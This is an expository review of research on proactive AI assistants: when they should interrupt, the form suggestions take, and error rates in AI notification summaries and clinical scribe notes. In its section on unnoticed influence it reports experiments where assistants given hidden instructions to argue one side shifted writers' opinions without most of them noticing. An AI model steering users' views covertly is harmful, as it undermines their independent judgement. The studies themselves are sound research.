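Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, built a filter that decides whether a coding plugin requests a suggestion from the language model. The filter uses signs of how the developer is working, such as typing speed, pauses, undo commands, open files, error counts and recent responses to suggestions, plus a numerical score for code complexity. It doesn't read the code's text or the prompt. The researchers trained a small classifier on 2,318 past suggestions, of which developers had accepted 426. The plugin requests a suggestion only if the classifier estimates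 a greater than 10% chance of acceptance.

The best predictor of whether a developer would accept a suggestion was whether they had been accepting suggestions recently. Fast, steady typing and frequent use of the editor's help and quick-fix functions were signs that suggestions were unwelcome. On test data, the filter blocked 41.6% of the suggestions that developers had rejected and only 3.5% of those they had accepted.

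In live use, the filter blocked 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate for the rest was 34.2%, up from 18.4% before the filter. The filter probably didn't cause the whole increase. If it had worked as it did on the test data, the rate would have risen to about 27%. Developers also accepted more suggestions in total (486, up from 427) from slightly fewer requests, which a filter that only removes suggestions can't directly cause. They may have become more receptive because they saw fewer bad suggestions, or they may have got used to the tool or moved on to different work. The study can't separate these explanations, because only nine people used the plugin regularly and the researchers compared two periods without a control group.

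Taken at face value, the 10% threshold is right if the benefit of an accepted suggestion is nine times the harm of an unwanted one. That may be reasonable for grey text that a developer can ignore, but the threshold would be far too low for a pop-up.

Deciding when to help someone across a whole desktop is hard because the software has to make sense of many kinds of activity. One approach is to send a log of recent activity to a language model every few seconds and ask whether to step in. One published desktop demo does this every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour, and pays for each check even when it decides to say nothing. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the language model in this step with a much smaller model. They represent activity as a graph, a network that links each event to the files, programs, web pages and searches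 involved, and to the events before and after it. If someone edits the same script five times, all five edits link to the same file. The smaller model uses these links to estimate how likely it is that the current event calls for help, and which of the linked items matter. A language model writes a suggestion only if the estimated likelihood is at least 50%.

The small model took about 11 milliseconds per event and was better than all eight alternatives, including the language models, at telling which events called for help. All 14 language models tested produced better suggestions with its help. The average gain was 16.7 points in F1, a score out of 100 that is high only when a system raises few false alarms and misses few opportunities to help.

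Deciding when to interrupt doesn't seem to require a large language model, and the check can run on an ordinary laptop. But most of the gain came from the prompt and from telling the model which files and pages to focus on, rather than from better timing. When the researchers kept everything else the same but had the language model make a suggestion at every event, the average score fell by only 3.2 points. An automated judge scored the suggestions on a standard test, so nobody in the experiment was interrupted. The fixed threshold of 50% also applies equally to a person in deep concentration and a person tidying a folder.

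Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, asked members of group chats when an AI should interject. They built PITCH, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), from 35 typed group chats among 89 participants, who discussed research or planned trips and events. Afterwards the participants wrote 384 factual messages that would have helped, such as the price of a bus fare. For each message, members of the group marked the ideal point in the chat, the range of acceptable points, or that the message shouldn't appear at all. The researchers then gave the messages to 15 AI models and tested when each would post them.

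When the models could read the whole chat before choosing when to interrupt, 57.8% of their choices matched someone's ideal point. When they saw the chat one turn at a time and had to decide on the spot, only 19.0% did. Of these live choices, 46.4% came before anyone's acceptable range had begun, and 1.0% came after every range had ended. Letting the models see five turns ahead raised the ideal matches only to 22.4%.

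The live task was also hard for people. Outsiders who read the chats turn by turn hit an ideal point 23.7% of the time and were too early 39.7% of the time, slightly better than the average model on both counts. The best model hit an ideal point 32.8% of the time. The task is hard partly because the first "yes" is final. If there is a 2% chance of wrongly saying yes at each turn, and the right moment is 25 turns away, the chance of speaking too early is about 40%.

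The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. They justified speaking by arguing that the message was relevant to the current turn in 92.8% of cases, and they considered waiting in only 0.14%. A message about hotel prices may be relevant as soon as someone mentions a trip, but it will be more useful once the group starts discussing where to stay. Models might improve if they considered whether a better moment was likely to come, though the researchers haven't tested this.

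PITCH studies group chats, where one badly timed message interrupts several people, and its participants judged the timing in hindsight. It also tests only one message at a time, so it can't show how people would feel about repeated messages. But its main finding should also apply to one person's work, where an assistant still has to act without knowing what the person will do next.

### A persistent assistant for programmers

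Chen and colleagues tested interruptions on real people and varied how often they occurred. Each of 65 students with programming experience spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive assistants. All the assistants used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The proactive ones could read the student's code and posted suggestions in the chat panel as one-line summaries that the student could expand.

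The standard proactive assistant made no suggestions while the student was typing or using the chat. It offered three suggestions after five seconds without activity, but waited at least 20 seconds after the last suggestion or interaction. If the student ran code that produced an error, the assistant made a suggestion at once, on the reasoning that the student wasn't writing then. A second version could also show how a suggestion would change the code. The third, "persistent" version cut the 20-second wait to five seconds, offered five suggestions instead of three, and left out some of the prompts that guided the standard version.

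All three versions helped students get more done than the ordinary chat assistant did. The share of automatic tests that their code passed rose by 18% with the standard version, 12.1% with the previews and 11.6% with the persistent version. Among students who tried each version, 90% preferred the standard one to the ordinary assistant and 80% preferred the one with previews, but only 47% preferred the persistent one, which students described as "distracting" and "annoying".

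Bui and Evangelopoulos describe this as a contrast between a "state-aware" assistant and a persistent one. That overstates what the experiment shows, because the standard and persistent versions looked the same and differed in how long they waited, how many suggestions they made and the prompts. The experiment is evidence that people dislike too many suggestions, but it doesn't test whether an assistant that senses the user's state is better than one that doesn't.

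The gain in output may also have come partly from access to the student's code, which the proactive assistants could see and the ordinary one couldn't. One student preferred the proactive assistant because "it had more context", but an assistant that waits for questions could have that context too. A fairer comparison would have given the ordinary assistant the code.

Students got more done with the persistent assistant, but many disliked it. Adamczyk and Bailey similarly found that badly timed pop-ups increased annoyance but not the time tasks took. A company that measured only output would have no reason to reject the persistent assistant, but its employees might turn it off within a week and then get no help from it.

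### Where the rule breaks

The formula needs B and C in the same unit, but there is no agreed way to measure B. The sales example used minutes because they are easy to add up, but a warning that prevents an embarrassing mistake or an idea that improves a report doesn't save a known number of minutes. In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a survey of research on always-on assistants, Tao An argues that this is what holds the field back. Health apps can avoid the problem. An exercise app, for example, can send or withhold a reminder at random, count the steps that follow and learn which moments work. A general assistant has no equivalent of the step count, so developers have no shared measure of success to train it on.

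Designers usually judge interruptions by how often users accept them, but acceptance is a poor measure when the stakes vary. Suppose an assistant notices what may be a changed clause in a contract. There is a 5% chance that the change matters, in which case catching it would save ten hours of work. Even if the user is concentrating and an interruption takes 10 minutes of their time, the assistant should speak if the chance that the change matters is above 10 / (10 + 600), or 1.6%. A filter trained only on acceptance would probably block the warning, because users dismiss 19 out of 20 warnings like it.

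Silence is also hard to interpret. A user who ignores a suggestion may not have seen it, may have found it useless, or may have learned something from it and typed a better version. Al Awad and colleagues counted a suggestion as rejected after 30 seconds of inactivity, though a developer might spend that time reading it carefully. Most people don't explicitly reject suggestions, because doing so takes attention and gives them little in return. When Chen and colleagues gave students buttons to accept or delete suggestions, the students used them only 75 times in total, 69 of them to accept, and some found the buttons unnecessary or distracting.

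Users who don't ask for help may still need it. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) report in *Sensing What Surveys Miss* that often fewer than 10% of people answering online surveys use the optional explanations. In their experiment, 32 people answered knowledge questions while software tracked their mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin, and offered explanations when they seemed to be struggling. Correct answers rose from 41% to 62%. Skin sensors would give an assistant a better estimate of p, but many workers would reasonably object to wearing them. Ekandjo's interviewees were already uneasy about telling an assistant that they were in a bad mood.

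Filtering makes the feedback problem worse. When a filter blocks a suggestion, nobody learns whether the user would have wanted it. To find out, the filter could occasionally let through a suggestion it would normally block, as the health apps do with their reminders, though this would cause some unwanted interruptions. LookOut also got evidence from users' actions. If a user opened the calendar soon after reading an email, the program recorded that email as one about scheduling, whether or not it had offered to help. Actions are better evidence than silence, but the program can use them only if it can recognise them.

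Few products seem to weigh when to interrupt. Bui and Evangelopoulos, who work at Google Labs, examined the public documentation of five coding agents, including GitHub's Copilot coding agent and Google's Jules. They found none that described calculating the cost of an interruption or treating silence as a deliberate choice, though vendors may do more than they document.

Until someone finds a good measure of benefit, users can supply some of the missing information. LookOut let them set its thresholds, and several of Chen and colleagues' students asked for a way to choose when the assistant was active or how often it spoke. With a setting such as "only tell me about contracts and deadlines this morning", users could indicate what matters to them and how much they mind interruptions, which software can't easily infer from typing speed. Designers can also make a wrong guess less disruptive,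 for instance by using a signal like a raised hand that the user can ignore, so the timing doesn't need to be as accurate.

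## The form a suggestion takes

An assistant can offer the same help in many forms. A warning that a quote contains an old price could be a dot beside the number, a comment in the margin, a pop-up or a spoken interruption. The form affects how easily the user can ignore the warning. It can also affect what the user writes next, often without the user noticing.

### Grey text at the cursor

Most people encounter AI writing suggestions inline. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, built a typical inline tool, like those in Gmail and Outlook. When the writer stops typing for three-quarters of a second, the editor sends the text so far to a language model on a server, and the model predicts how it might continue. About a second and a half after the writer's last keystroke, grey text starts to appear after the cursor, letter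 by letter, until it is at least two sentences long. Each press of the Tab key accepts one word. The writer can also ask for a different suggestion, or dismiss the text by continuing to type.

Ignoring a suggestion shown in grey text takes no action, but it does take attention, because it's hard to look at words without reading them. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) point out in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* that new content on a screen attracts attention. An irrelevant suggestion can disrupt what the writer is holding in mind, and a relevant one can replace the word the writer was about to choose.

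For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece with an inline assistant, and played back each session to help them remember it. One of them, a trained writer, said "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The writer started typing faster to leave the assistant no pause to fill.

The same researchers measured how the assistant affected writing time, using logs of 1,291 writing sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. On average, people with the assistant took about 31% of their essay from it but finished only 7.5% sooner, in about 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for roughly 110 seconds. Some of that was ordinary thinking time, so the researchers looked at when people without the assistant paused and calculated that suggestions would have been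 visible to them for 72 seconds. People with the assistant probably spent the difference, at least 37 seconds or about 15% of their writing time, reading and judging suggestions.

These logs come from GPT-3, a model that was already old by 2026, and from paid volunteers writing on a set topic. People would accept a better model's suggestions more often, but they would still have to read them. Suppose someone reads 240 words a minute and types 40. A 24-word suggestion takes 6 seconds to read and would take 36 seconds to type. If the writer accepts one suggestion in three, 18 seconds of reading saves 36 seconds of typing. If the writer accepts one in six, the reading takes as long as the typing would have. This estimate leaves out the time a suggestion saves in composing a sentence and the time the writer loses recovering an interrupted thought.

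Average acceptance rates also hide large differences between people. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, one person in ten took more than three-quarters of their post from the assistant, while about one in four accepted nothing, so the suggestions only gave them more to read.

### From a small mark to a spoken interruption

Grey text is one of the less noticeable forms because it is faint, though it sits exactly where the writer is looking. A small mark, such as an underline beneath a doubtful word, is even less noticeable and shows only that there is a comment. A margin comment is easier to see than grey text, but the writer can leave it until the end of the paragraph. A raised-hand icon, like the one in video-call software, signals that the assistant has something to say and is waiting for permission. A pop-up covers part of the work, and the user usually has to close it. Speech is the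 most noticeable form, because people can look away from text but can't easily stop hearing a voice.

Grey text can take more attention than a raised hand, even though the raised hand is easier to notice. Grey text shows the whole suggestion at once, while a mark or a raised hand only announces one, so someone who ignores it reads nothing. But people who see only an announcement have to decide whether to look without knowing what the suggestion is. An underlined price gives them a better clue than a dot in the corner of the window.

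### Jarvis, a meeting agent that raises its hand

*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent of the same name that reads a document before joining a Zoom call where a group will discuss it. The agent is designed to contribute when people get a fact from the document wrong or can't remember one. After each remark, a language model checks for such a problem, and another check looks for signs that somebody has already solved it. Jarvis contributes only if the model detects the same unsolved problem twice and Jarvis can cite a sentence from the document. Waiting for the second detection gives people time to correct themselves. When the researchers removed this delay in a test on scripted conversations, Jarvis spoke too soon in 80% of the cases where a speaker was about to fix their own mistake.

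In its speaking mode, Jarvis waits for two seconds of silence before it talks and stops if someone talks over it. In its raised-hand mode, it raises a hand in Zoom and speaks only after someone says a phrase such as "go ahead, agent". If nobody does within 60 seconds, it drops the point.

The researchers tried both modes with 23 people in 14 sessions. Each call had two or three people, including a researcher who led the discussion and made deliberate mistakes. On a five-point scale, participants rated the speaking mode 3.57 for not being intrusive and the raised hand 4.70. For not interrupting others, they rated the speaking mode 3.83 and the raised hand 4.57.

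Every group tried the speaking mode first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the raised hand from the effect of getting used to Jarvis, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe participants as preferring the raised hand, which slightly overstates the result, because ten people chose it, five chose speaking and eight said it depended. Still, the direction of the result is plausible, since a raised hand doesn't take up everyone's time as a spoken remark does.

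The raised hand also had disadvantages. Half the waits for permission lasted less than about 6.5 seconds, but one in ten lasted more than 50 seconds, because people let the current speaker finish. Nine contributions expired while Jarvis waited. In nine other cases, someone supplied the right fact while the hand was up, and Jarvis repeated it. In one session, the leader corrected a figure to 90 participants and Jarvis gave the same number three seconds later.

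A raised hand can also spare people some embarrassment, because the group can decide whether a correction is worth making in public. One participant said that being corrected "over and over" was "a little embarrassing". In the study, though, the researcher leading the session gave permission. In an ordinary meeting, the person in charge might be the one who made the mistake, and might prefer to ignore the raised hand.

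Of Jarvis's 164 contributions, 148 matched the document, 15 were partly right and one was wrong, and Jarvis never got to say the wrong one aloud. But neither Jarvis nor anyone else resolved 49 of the 223 mistakes and open questions in the sessions. Oh and colleagues warn that Jarvis's silence does not guarantee that everyone has their facts right.

### Tags that fade from the margin

In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a much quieter form, AI "thought partners" that comment on a draft in progress. The writer gives each partner a role, such as finding evidence or defending the opposing view, and describes when it would be useful, for example when an argument covers only one side. A partner may step in after a five-second pause, at the end of a sentence, or when the writer selects text and then stops.

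At such a moment, a fast language model reads the draft and the last 15 seconds of keystrokes and chooses up to two partners, or none. Each partner's emoji and name appear on a small tag to the right of the text. If the writer keeps typing, the tag fades and disappears after 15 seconds. Clicking the tag opens a card that briefly describes what the writer seems to be doing and then asks a question. One partner, for instance, asked how the writer might use an anecdote about a famous tennis player's training. With another click, the writer can have the partner add or revise text in the document.

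Sixteen employees of a large software company used the tool for a week. Over 66 writing sessions they saw 1,100 tags, about one per minute of writing. They ignored 58% of the tags, opened 20% without going further, and asked the partner to write something in the remaining 22%.

People gave the tool an average of 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness, even though it made one suggestion a minute. One participant called the fading "perfect because when I didn't want them, it kind of disappeared". This fits Horvitz's rule, since it makes sense for an assistant to offer help more often if each unwanted offer wastes very little time.

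People ignored 64% of the tags that followed a pause but only 35% of those that followed selecting text. They asked the partner to write 12% of the time after a pause and 54% of the time after a selection. The difference evidently arises because someone who has selected a sentence usually wants to do something with it.

Most participants liked getting questions instead of instructions because they still felt in control. But questions don't help people who lack the knowledge to answer them. One participant said, "you actually have to tell me what I missed". If a tool has identified an outdated price, it should name that price instead of asking, "Have you considered whether your prices are current?"

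The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the partners improved anyone's writing or whether the same suggestions would have been less welcome as pop-ups. All the participants already used AI for writing at least weekly, and the researchers asked them to leave out confidential work, which probably excluded some of their most important documents. The tags look alike and vanish after 15 seconds whether they lead to an idea for an anecdote or a note about a factual mistake, which is fine for the anecdote but not for the mistake.

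### Influence that people don't notice

Arnold and colleagues showed that even single-word predictions can change what people write. They asked 109 people to write captions for 12 photographs each on a touchscreen keyboard. The keyboard always showed three suggested next words for four of the captions, showed none for another four, and showed them for the rest only when the system's confidence was high. The order of these conditions varied from person to person, so practice can't explain the results.

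The researchers called a word predictable if it would have been one of the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this measure to every caption, including those written without suggestions. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer unpredictable words. A person might write "man" where they would otherwise have written "hitter" or "baseball player". The keyboard offered the most likely words and people used them, although nobody had designed it to promote bland captions.

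Jakesch and colleagues studied a writing tool that promoted a view. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help, and the rest had an inline GPT-3 assistant with hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad for society. People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue in a given sentence that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

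In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect size, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers, was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Both are small by the usual conventions. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

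The assistant also affected the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing, so haste doesn't fully explain the results. Bhat and colleagues' interviews suggest another reason. People asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion instead of what they thought, which made suggestions much easier to accept. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Another cited the suggestions they had turned down as evidence that the assistant had no influence.

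In the logs, the odds that an essay covered a topic were about four times as high if the writer had seen a suggestion about it. Some of that link probably exists because the assistant continues what the writer has already written, so a sentence about loneliness leads it to suggest more text about loneliness. But the researchers assigned writers at random to a favourable or a critical assistant, and the two assistants led people to different topics. The writers' own interests can't explain that difference.

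Dolan (2026) describes two further experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Bhat and others in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who saw inline suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. Reading a list of the assistant's arguments before writing had a weaker effect.

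According to Dolan, even the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions shifted their views. Williams-Ceci's own wording is more cautious and could mean only that the average shift holds when the analysis includes those people. The claim that merely seeing suggestions is enough to shift views therefore needs more evidence.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This design is stronger because it measures change in the same person. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its view, while people who wrote alone didn't. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

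These experiments measured opinions soon after a single session, so they can't show whether the change lasts. Repeated use might add to it, or people might learn to discount the suggestions. The researchers made the assistants argue for one side, which ordinary email programs aren't designed to do. The opinion experiments also share several authors, so an independent team still needs to repeat them. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the influence may not matter much in a banal email.

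The risk in the caption study is probably more relevant to everyday work. Suppose a manager writing a performance review pauses after "Sam" and accepts "is a reliable member of the team". The phrase isn't wrong, but the manager may have been about to write that Sam rescued the project in March.

### Whether a louder form would help

If quiet suggestions influence people without their noticing, a designer could make the suggestions more noticeable, but people would then probably use them less. Only five of the 23 people who tried Jarvis preferred it to speak without asking, and fewer than half of the students who tried Chen and colleagues' persistent coding assistant preferred it to an ordinary one. Using inline suggestions less might be a small loss, though. If taking 31% of an essay from the assistant saves only about 20 seconds, taking half as much can't add many seconds to the writing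 time.

The bigger problem is that making suggestions more noticeable wouldn't necessarily reveal their influence. People in these experiments saw the suggestions, and many read them closely, but they missed the slant, which is hard to spot because it lies partly in what the assistant never suggests. Bold type or a chime wouldn't show them the missing arguments. Even an explicit warning didn't help, although the researchers wonder whether a warning beside each suggestion would work better than one before or after the task.

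Changing where and when a suggestion appears seems more promising than making it more noticeable. Bhat and colleagues recommend inline suggestions only where the writer's direction is already clear, such as at the end of a half-typed sentence. They would move suggestions that could change the topic or the argument to a sidebar, and offer several alternatives instead of one polished sentence. The weaker effect of the list of arguments gives this idea some support, but none of these studies compared a sidebar with inline grey text.

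A sidebar can influence people too. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants said a partner's suggestion "became like a kind of my idea". That might be harmless, since people also get ideas from colleagues. But a writer who wants to know which ideas were their own could write down their main points before turning suggestions on, then compare them with the finished text. This follows from Bhat and colleagues' finding that suggestions often arrived before people had finished thinking, though none of the experiments tried it.

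Louder forms, such as pop-ups, suit factual warnings better than suggested wording, because the user can check a fact. If an account manager sees a pop-up warning that a quote contains last year's price, she can check the price list. She can compare a suggested phrase like "we value our long partnership" only with what she meant to say, which she may no longer remember.

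## Summaries and notes made in the background

Summaries and notes carry a different risk from suggested phrases because they replace something the user may never read or hear. A suggested phrase isn't used until the user accepts it, so the user at least reads it.

Tools that write summaries or notes in the background all work in roughly the same way. They capture material, such as incoming messages, speech from a microphone or pictures of the screen, and transcribe any speech. A language model then selects what seems to matter and condenses it into a few lines, which the tool gives the user in place of the original.

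A summary saves the user attention by giving them thirty words to read instead of six hundred, but errors can enter at every step before they read it. The microphone may miss a word, the transcript may contain the wrong drug name, and the model may drop a condition or join two unrelated facts. The summary looks equally tidy in each case. A reader might doubt an invented statement, but can find an omission only by going back to the original, which takes up the attention the tool had saved.

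### Apple's news headlines

Notification summaries shorten the alerts on a phone, whereas batching only delays them. Apple describes the summaries as a way to scan notifications for key details, for example when a group chat is busy. Willison (2024), a software developer, understood that a small language model running on the phone writes the summaries.

In December 2024 one of these summaries, displayed with the BBC's logo, falsely told some iPhone users that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reports that another summary named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts final before it had been played. Willison describes a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, which the phone shortened to "Netanyahu arrested".

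That last error shows how little room there is to condense a headline that an editor has already cut to a few words. Dropping "warrant" turned a court's decision into an event that never happened. The summary saved the reader perhaps two seconds. The reader had no reason to suspect that the phone had reworded the headline, since the alert seemed to come from the newspaper's own app.

The BBC complained about Apple's AI-generated news summaries in December 2024. Apple promised in January to make the AI's role clearer, but critics said this wasn't enough, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. In mid-January 2025 Apple switched off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps. It kept them for other apps but put the text in italics.

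The news summaries came back with iOS 26 later that year, after a trial in test versions. People now choose whether to turn them on for news apps, and anyone who turns them on sees a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* also mentions an option to report a bad summary. Each summarised alert has a label that names Apple Intelligence as its source.

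The label fixes the worst part of the original design, because readers no longer blame the BBC for the phone's mistake. It helps much less with catching mistakes, since correct and incorrect summaries carry the same label. Readers who follow the advice to verify each headline have to open each article, which takes longer than reading the original headline.

9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reports that its writer used to find about one inaccurate summary a week and couldn't recall any since the feature returned. That is encouraging, but people only discover a wrong summary if they read the original. There is some evidence that the weakness remains for unclear messages. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* tested Apple's model on 900 ambiguous social scenarios, and the model invented an association 15% of the time. As AppleInsider points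 out, the researchers wrote the messages to be ambiguous, so the rate for ordinary messages is probably much lower.

### A month of unread originals

Even a much lower error rate can produce several misleading summaries a month. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone gets 40 message summaries a day for 21 working days, or 840 in a month, and opens the original a quarter of the time. They know the other 630 messages only from the summary. If 1% of summaries are misleading, about six of those 630 are. The chance that none is misleading is 0.99 to the power of 630, or about 0.2%.

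Most of the six or so misleading summaries a month won't matter. If one in ten causes real trouble, that happens about 0.63 times a month, or seven or eight times a year. If each unopened message saves ten seconds, the summaries save 105 minutes a month. The summaries are therefore worth having as long as a serious mistake takes less than about two and three-quarter hours to fix (105 / 0.63 = 167 minutes). A missed contract clause would probably take longer than that, unlike a missed lunch invitation.

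The calculation makes the summaries look better than they are, because people use the summaries to decide which originals look important enough to open. If the summary of a lawyer's message leaves out the changed clause, the message looks routine, and the person is less likely to open it than the others.

### Doctors' notes

Researchers have studied this trade-off most carefully in medicine, where many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties at UCLA. For two months, one group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another could use Nabla, and a control group wrote notes as before.

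Among doctors using the AI scribe Nabla, the average time spent on a note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The control group, which had no scribe, also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla itself saved about 23 seconds a note, or less than eight minutes a day for a doctor who writes 20 notes. DAX, another AI scribe, saved no significant time.

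Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so the average across all visits understates the time saved when they did use it. If all the saved time came from those visits, the saving would be about 78 seconds per visit with Nabla, though doctors presumably picked the visits that suited the tool.

Doctors with scribes also reported a lower task load and less work exhaustion. On a 400-point scale, task load was about 40 points lower in the DAX group than in the control group and about 32 points lower in the Nabla group, though the Nabla result was barely compatible with no effect. Since the DAX group improved without saving time, the relief may have come from not having to type and listen at once. But the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, and those who were pleased to get one may have given more positive survey answers.

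A trial at UW Health in Wisconsin found larger time savings. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 practitioners started using a scribe in three waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. After excluding some faulty extreme values, the researchers found that time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. The share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. An apparent drop in work outside working hours was no longer significant after the extreme values were excluded, and Consultant360, a medical news site, reports no significant rise in professional fulfilment.

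The UW practitioners used the scribe for a median of 71% of their notes, which probably explains much of the difference from UCLA. Both trials are small, though, and *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of this research, rates the evidence for time savings as low-certainty. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study in which the notes got longer, so some of the time saved in writing them may be spent by whoever reads them next.

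### What goes wrong in the notes

The UCLA doctors said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives error rates from UC Davis Health, where doctors from a 31-person pilot checked 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, invented statements in 11.5%, and material in the wrong place or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. One note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. The doctors judged that 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could do serious harm if left uncorrected.

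These doctors worked from memory, a median of nearly four hours after the visit, so they may have missed omissions of things they had also forgotten. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, had transcripts to compare with the notes. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used an AI model to search the 565 resulting notes for errors. Two AI reviewers, one of them the model that had done the search, then tried to refute each suspected error that the search had rated important enough. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. A doctor who checked 21 of the surviving errors agreed with 20.

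Some of the errors would be hard to spot in a finished note. Two of the scribes wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had examined the patient. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note listed an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. In another consultation, the doctor proposed a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and the note recorded that the splint had been fitted.

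Absurd errors in AI-written notes are safer than plausible ones because readers are more likely to notice them. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient reports no fun. Anyone who reads the note will catch those mistakes, but a made-up allergy looks just like a real one.

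The one-in-three figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instructions to their AI reviewer, the share of suspected errors it confirmed went from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes had at least one error. Doctors' own notes also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's study that found invented statements in 31% of AI notes and 20% of notes doctors wrote for the same visits.

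Error rates look much lower per sentence than per note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 AI-written sentences, which found an invention rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. If inventions occurred independently, a 20-sentence note would have a 26% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁰ ≈ 0.26). Real errors tend to cluster in the same notes, so the true share would be lower. Anyone comparing products needs to know which rate the vendor is quoting.

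The UW team also graded 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.57 for thoroughness and 4.44 for accuracy. These scores seem good, but the team's methods list a language model as the judge of documentation quality. A note that omits a fact can look complete to an AI judge as well as to a person, a problem Fox and colleagues call "omission blindness" in the title of a companion paper.

### How much doctors change

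Hospitals count on doctors to correct the drafts before signing them. At UC Davis, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which probably reflects their specialties and habits more than the quality of their drafts.

Light editing may mean that the draft was good or that the doctor barely looked at it. Since 18% of the checked notes had an omission, some of the 14.9% probably went into the record with something missing, but Taylor and colleagues don't link the two measurements.

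Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger Swedish deployment in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* and found a median editing time of 93 seconds, which didn't fall significantly as clinicians got used to the tool. That figure excludes 138,196 notes for which the software recorded no edits. Clinicians may have used those notes unchanged, corrected them later in the medical record system or thrown them away. Some of the researchers work for the scribe's maker, though an independent researcher did the statistics.

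The Swedish scribe makes clinicians wait through a review period before they can move a note into the medical record. This is sensible because skipping the check doesn't let them file the note any sooner. But the wait doesn't ensure that they read the note, and a clinician with automation bias, the habit of following a system's advice instead of checking it, could spend the time answering email.

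### Meeting notes and screen histories

A typical AI note-taker transcribes a meeting and sends out a summary with a list of decisions and tasks. The summary often goes to people who weren't there, whereas a doctor who signs an AI-drafted note was at least present at the visit.

The scribe errors suggest what to look for in meeting notes. Fox and colleagues found planned tests recorded as done, and alternatives recorded as prescriptions. In a meeting, the equivalent would be a proposal recorded as a decision. If a product manager says "we could move the launch to May, or keep April and drop the export feature", the notes might record that the launch is moving to May. A colleague who skipped the call may then tell a customer. The equivalent of misattribution would be assigning a task to someone who only asked about it.

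Keeping the recording lets anyone check the notes against it, but also preserves everything people said, including remarks they would never have put in writing. The Swedish scribe never stores the audio, which protects patients but means that nobody can replay the visit to settle a doubt about the note. A designer can't fully provide both privacy and checking, though deleting recordings after a few weeks would still allow most checks, since doubts about a meeting usually arise soon after it.

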